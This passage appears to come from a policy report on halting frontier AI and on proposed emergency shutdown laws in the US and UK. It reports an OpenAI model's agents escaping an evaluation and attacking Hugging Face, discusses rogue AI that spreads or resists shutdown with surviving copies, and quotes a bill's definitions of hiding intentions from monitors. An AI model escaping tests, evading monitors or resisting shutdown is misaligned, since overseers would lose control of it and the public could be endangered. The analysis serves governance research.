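A cluster that governments might not find could therefore break the main limit in less than two weeks, but it would still be too slow to compete with frontier projects. A training run that uses 100,000 chips for three months would take 1,000 chips about 25 years. Even if the agreement failed to enforce its own limit, it could still prevent secret projects from matching the largest ones, as long as the most capable models continue to need that much compute.

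Better algorithms could remove this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips two years today would take the same chips eight months after one year of progress and nine days after four. Over the two to five years needed to develop secure chip controls, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 9 to 243. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gave about two years' worth of progress at once.

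This is why the draft agreement also restricts research, which most readers will probably find harder to accept than limits on chips. It would ban or supervise work on more capable general-purpose models, more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce the restrictions. The book argues that most scientists don't want to break the law, and that a ban would slow progress even if some ignored it. But if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, progress will no longer be limited by the small number of skilled people.

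Training can also be spread across many places. In theory, 100 clusters of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, but they would need much longer in practice because ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. The agreement forbids combining small clusters in this way and restricts research that would make it easier. Inspectors would still have to notice that 100 ordinary-looking computer rooms were working on the same job.

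### Last resorts

Everything so far assumes that people control the machines they want to stop, but Barnett and colleagues also consider a rogue AI running somewhere without permission. Responders would try to find it, for example through its internet address, and cut it off from services it could use to spread, such as cloud accounts and online payments. Stronger identity checks at those services would help, but companies would need to introduce them beforehand.

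In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidents from cases in which an AI resists control. For accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that suspend trading on stock exchanges. For an AI that resists, he proposes isolating the system first, then, if necessary, shutting down networks and data centres, and finally cutting the electricity supply. Responders would have to remove every copy before restoring service, because a dormant one could restart the incident.

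A large-scale power loss could kill people who depend on medical equipment and would disrupt food supplies. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare for the damage a shutdown itself would do. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that hospitals and food supplies can withstand it.

In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three global last resorts against a rogue AI: specialised AI tools to fight it, an internet shutdown, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere whose electromagnetic pulses would disable electronics. He found that existing options might not work against an AI that had spread around the world, and that the most drastic ones would do enormous harm. They therefore can't be relied on to make up for a slow early response.

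### Surveillance, lost benefits and concentrated power

A wide halt would give governments a great deal of power. Barnett and colleagues call their measures a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". A system that tracks chips and researchers to prevent dangerous training could also help a government watch its critics. A tool for disabling another country's chips would be a weapon as well as a safeguard, and thieves might try to steal it.

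Supporters reply that waiting would lead to worse surveillance. As long as dangerous training needs a large data centre, inspectors can leave personal computers alone. Once algorithms improve enough for such training to run on home machines, governments would have to watch those too or give up. Scher and colleagues add that, without a halt, superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is reasonably close, since anyone else would be accepting new government powers now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come.

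A halt can be designed to reduce the risk of abuse. MIRI thinks shared international control is less likely to lead to lasting authoritarian rule than a halt imposed by one country that has won the AI race. Lifland and colleagues prefer compute shares to risk scores on this point, because a government can't easily use one fixed percentage to punish a company it dislikes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, for which the government never published its technical case, suggests that this is a practical concern.

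A halt would also delay benefits. The draft agreement leaves current models in use and makes exceptions for work such as medical research and self-driving cars. But the authors expect the halt could last decades, and nobody can say which discoveries a more capable general-purpose model would have made in that time. They accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A critic who puts the chance far lower could reasonably prefer a short pause or stronger safeguards.

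Ending a halt could be dangerous too. Lifland and colleagues warn that unused chips could pile up during an international slowdown. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could start using them all at once, and AI could advance much faster than it did before the halt. Their long-term plan, *AI 2040*, tries to deter this through what they call "mutually assured compute destruction".

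## Proposed legal powers to order a halt

When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export controls, and lawyers disagreed about whether those controls were broad enough. Lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed powers designed for AI. Each proposal specifies a trigger, the event that must occur before the power can be used, and the official who decides. It may also set deadlines for reporting, obeying and appealing. These details determine how much response time a law would save, while its definitions determine which models it would not cover.

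### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor. This was two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* presented the incident as background to the bill. But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The drafters probably did not have the incident in mind, and the bill is poorly suited to it.

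The bill covers a company that meets all three of these conditions:

- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a system's inference, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version of the model. These measures could make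 officials more willing to act early, because a hospital that uses the model, for example, could keep working while they investigated.

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. An AI system causes such an incident if it does any of the following outside structured testing:

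- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage through unintended conduct
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| CISA issues rules on shutdown ability | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
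| The company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The Secretary decides whether to give an order | No limit |
| The company secures the weights, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed | As soon as practicable |
| The government checks, for example by inspection | No limit |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days; silence counts as refusal |
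| The company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The order would stay in force while the company asks the Secretary to reconsider. The bill would mainly speed up the decision, because officials would not have to look for a legal basis during an emergency. It would also make verification part of the process. But a company could take 15 days to tell the government that something had gone wrong, which is slow compared with the less than five hours Anthropic needed to carry out the June order.

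### An unreleased model that misbehaves in a test

Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of an evaluation, as happened at OpenAI. The model has no outside users and has earned no revenue. OpenAI would still be a covered company under the bill because it sells access to other large models, and the government could argue that OpenAI's duties extend to every large system it runs. The company could reply that the bill ties those duties to the systems it sells. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a developer that kept all its models internal.

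The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. The bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents left that environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI's agents were still working on their assigned tasks when they attacked Hugging Face. Congress could settle this by specifying that the exclusion ends once a model affects systems outside the test.

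CISA could extend the bill to developers that have only internal models, because the bill requires the agency to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year. The bill doesn't let CISA change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for tests.

The first warning signs at OpenAI might have counted as incidents despite the exclusion, because they came in May during training, which is not obviously a test. An internal team saw some of the behaviour on 26 May. If the company became "aware" of it then, its report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report prompted by the alert of 19 July would have been due on 3 August, nine days after OpenAI had stopped the model. The reporting rule would have helped only if staff had recognised the early behaviour as an incident.

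The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred, so a capability test couldn't trigger one. If a test showed that a model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, the Secretary would have to wait until the model did something on the list. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic either, because the evidence was a jailbreak that researchers had found by testing, and nobody had reported any harm.

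The bill does not list training as an activity that companies must be able to stop. An order to stop a model's inference would interrupt reinforcement learning on that model, since the model has to produce answers before anyone can reward them. But the company could keep pre-training a successor, which would not become a covered system until its development had used more than $100 million of computing power. The bill would therefore allow an order to halt one model, or sometimes only one activity, but not a company's research.

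### What disobeying would cost

A company that failed to keep the required shutdown ability could be fined up to $2 million a day. Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The smaller maximum fine would be about 1% of that daily revenue, and the larger about 11%.

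Whether a maximum fine of 11% is enough depends on how much money a company would lose by obeying the order. Suppose its best model brings in $100 million a day and costs $60 million a day to run. Switching the model off would lose the company $40 million a day, twice the maximum fine, and customers could also move to rivals. Financially, the company would do better to keep the model running and pay the fine. For a less important model, the fine would be larger than the loss.

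The Secretary can impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance. Executives who defied a court order would risk contempt. Anthropic obeyed the June directive, which carried the threat of criminal penalties, within hours and without being fined. A fine tied to revenue would keep pace with the industry better than a fixed sum, given that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier.

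### Misuse of an emergency power

The trigger is too narrow to cover a dangerous test result, but it may still be broad enough to cover ordinary misbehaviour. An incident occurs whenever a model hides an "intention" from a monitor or pursues an unintended goal, even if it does no damage. Evaluators often can't tell what a model intends. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find something in its models' behaviour that met the definition, and the company would have to obey the order while the Secretary reconsidered it.

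Supporters can answer that the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, and that the Secretary must consult two other officials, report to Congress and face review by an appeals court. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard" when Roll Call reported its introduction. But the bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress, and disclosure laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. The public might wait a long time to learn the government's reasons for an order, as it is still waiting in the Fable 5 case.

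Requiring a judge to approve every order in advance would slow the response. Lawmakers could get much of the same protection by requiring a prompt explanation and a quick court hearing after the stop. A British proposal includes the requirement for a prompt explanation.

### Britain's proposed power over data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause NC12 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs supported it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. The clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run.

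The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to life on a large scale. Ministers could therefore act before the worst harm occurred. They could also act when people had used AI to attack a network, whereas the American bill focuses on systems that behave in unintended ways.

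Closing a data centre would stop any training there as well as the services it runs. But the emergency has to involve an AI system available to many people in Britain or to operators of essential services. NC12, like the American bill, might not apply if an unreleased model caused the same damage.

The clause's main advantage is that it would make data centres prepare for a shutdown. The regulations would have to require them to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would also have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. OpenAI faced no such condition in July, when it restarted its cyber tests two days after finding that its package service had been compromised.

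Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate. If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. Compensation matters because a shutdown might hurt a data centre operator that did nothing wrong, and because the prospect of paying it would give ministers a reason to avoid careless orders.

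MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other amendments, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Whether they added the clause to the bill is unconfirmed, but backbench amendments seldom succeed without the government's support. Another amendment in the debate would have required Britain's cyber-incident team to send technical information about incidents involving machine learning to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. The American bill's deadline is 15 days, but the British deadline would begin only after someone had notified the team.

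By late August the bill was in committee in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment in which Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones ask whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers generative AI models. Parliament was still discussing whether parts of the law would apply to AI companies.

A British shutdown power would also do little about a model that runs abroad. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the American order on Fable 5 as an example of a foreign decision that could disrupt British plans. Britain could close its own data centres, but it could not have kept Fable 5 running, or stopped it if the American government had wanted it to stay online.

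### Three bills that would act before release

Three more American proposals would let the government stop a model before it causes an incident. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

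| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Condition for release | No licence and no binding federal safety standards | Approval in advance | Government-set safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
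| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency halt orders |
| Stage in early December | Revised bill | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

MONITOR would require the regulator's approval before release, so a model would be held back if officials couldn't agree, just as Japan's reactors stayed off after their inspections. FRONTIER would instead give officials a power to block, so the model could go on sale unless they decided to stop it. MONITOR would therefore be more useful when a test result is inconclusive, but it would delay harmless models if the regulator had too few staff. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

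SAFE goes further by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. SAFE is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development.

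SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position after July would have a claim against the developer even if regulators had missed the danger. Liability would give developers a reason to stop a suspicious test before anyone ordered them to.

Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the commerce secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in those 18 months. If Anthropic kept up the average pace of its Mythos releases in 2026, one every 72 days, it would release seven more models. For much of this period, the secretary could order a halt but would not yet have the evaluators whose findings might justify one.

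Some delay is hard to avoid because a new regulator has to hire testers and write standards, but outside auditors could start sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Congress could let those auditors report to the commerce secretary from the day the law passed and add the formal standards later. Their reports would provide evidence for decisions about using the emergency power while CAISI was still building its team.

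Other critics want the rules to be mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a September letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government, independent audits and no loss of strong state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision keeps stronger state laws but still lacks the binding federal standards that the groups consider essential.

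### Amodei's five principles and the 60 to 90 day wait

Amodei set out his own outline for a law on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what it would require:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test every frontier model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
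3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the second principle would let the government stop a training run because of the risk it posed, without waiting for an incident. For the fourth, Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future models.

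As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff could keep using the old model in the meantime, so:

delay = length of wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model)

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old (invented) | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
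| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times as fast | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

Like the nine-month rule that Lifland and colleagues describe, the wait would slow research most when progress was fast. It would also give evaluators time for slower tests. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices took 57 days, so evaluators could finish the practical part of a similar trial within the wait if they recruited participants beforehand.

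The rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone would have to define that phrase. A company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none of them qualified. Comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait would close this loophole, because small improvements would add up.

### Regulatory capture and competition with China

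Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by costing small rivals more than large incumbents. Some researchers had the same suspicion about Anthropic's earlier calls for a slowdown. Scientific American reported that one such call came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw such statements as business strategy.

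The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it could even make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. A company seeking protection from stricter laws might well write such a bill.

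The November principles are harder to explain that way, since they would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. They would also apply to frontier models, which few small companies can afford to build. But an incumbent could still gain if only companies with large compliance teams could pass the tests. The charge is therefore easier to judge from a bill's details than from a list of principles. Thresholds like the Kill Switch Act's $500 million in revenue exempt small companies, and rules that preserve state laws do not let large ones escape stricter regulation.

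Amodei replies that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one company that defects could put the public at risk. This is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's preferred rules are the right ones. He also wants blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process after June, but so does anyone worried about the misuse of emergency powers.

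None of the American proposals would bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to slow down without letting authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. He would combine domestic rules with controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on Chinese use of data centres from abroad, better security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. If these measures worked, American companies would have more time to spend on safety.

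Someone who thinks China will catch up anyway could object that the measures only postpone the problem. Lifland and colleagues estimate the American lead at four to eight months, so a company that lost 45 days on each new model could use up even an eight-month lead within six models. This assumes that Chinese companies keep advancing at their old speed, which Lifland and colleagues doubt. The objection is also weaker against an emergency order for one dangerous model, because a country gains little from leaving an uncontrolled system running.

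### Whether Congress will act in time

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. SAFE's sponsors had published only an outline, released on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a later discussion draft.

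Democrats will control both houses from January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has promised to make AI a top priority. The president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate, because they have seen how inaction hurts them.

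Even if the president signed SAFE as early as 1 July 2027, most of its measures would not begin until January 2029. The Kill Switch Act's rules would be due sooner, by the end of September 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Congress could pass an emergency halt power before standards or licences, because it needs less preparation and both proposals with a Republican sponsor, the Kill Switch Act and SAFE, include one. Two Republicans are not a majority, but Congress could pass the power separately while it debated the rest. The power would have to cover unreleased models and tests that go wrong to be useful against the kind of failure seen in July.
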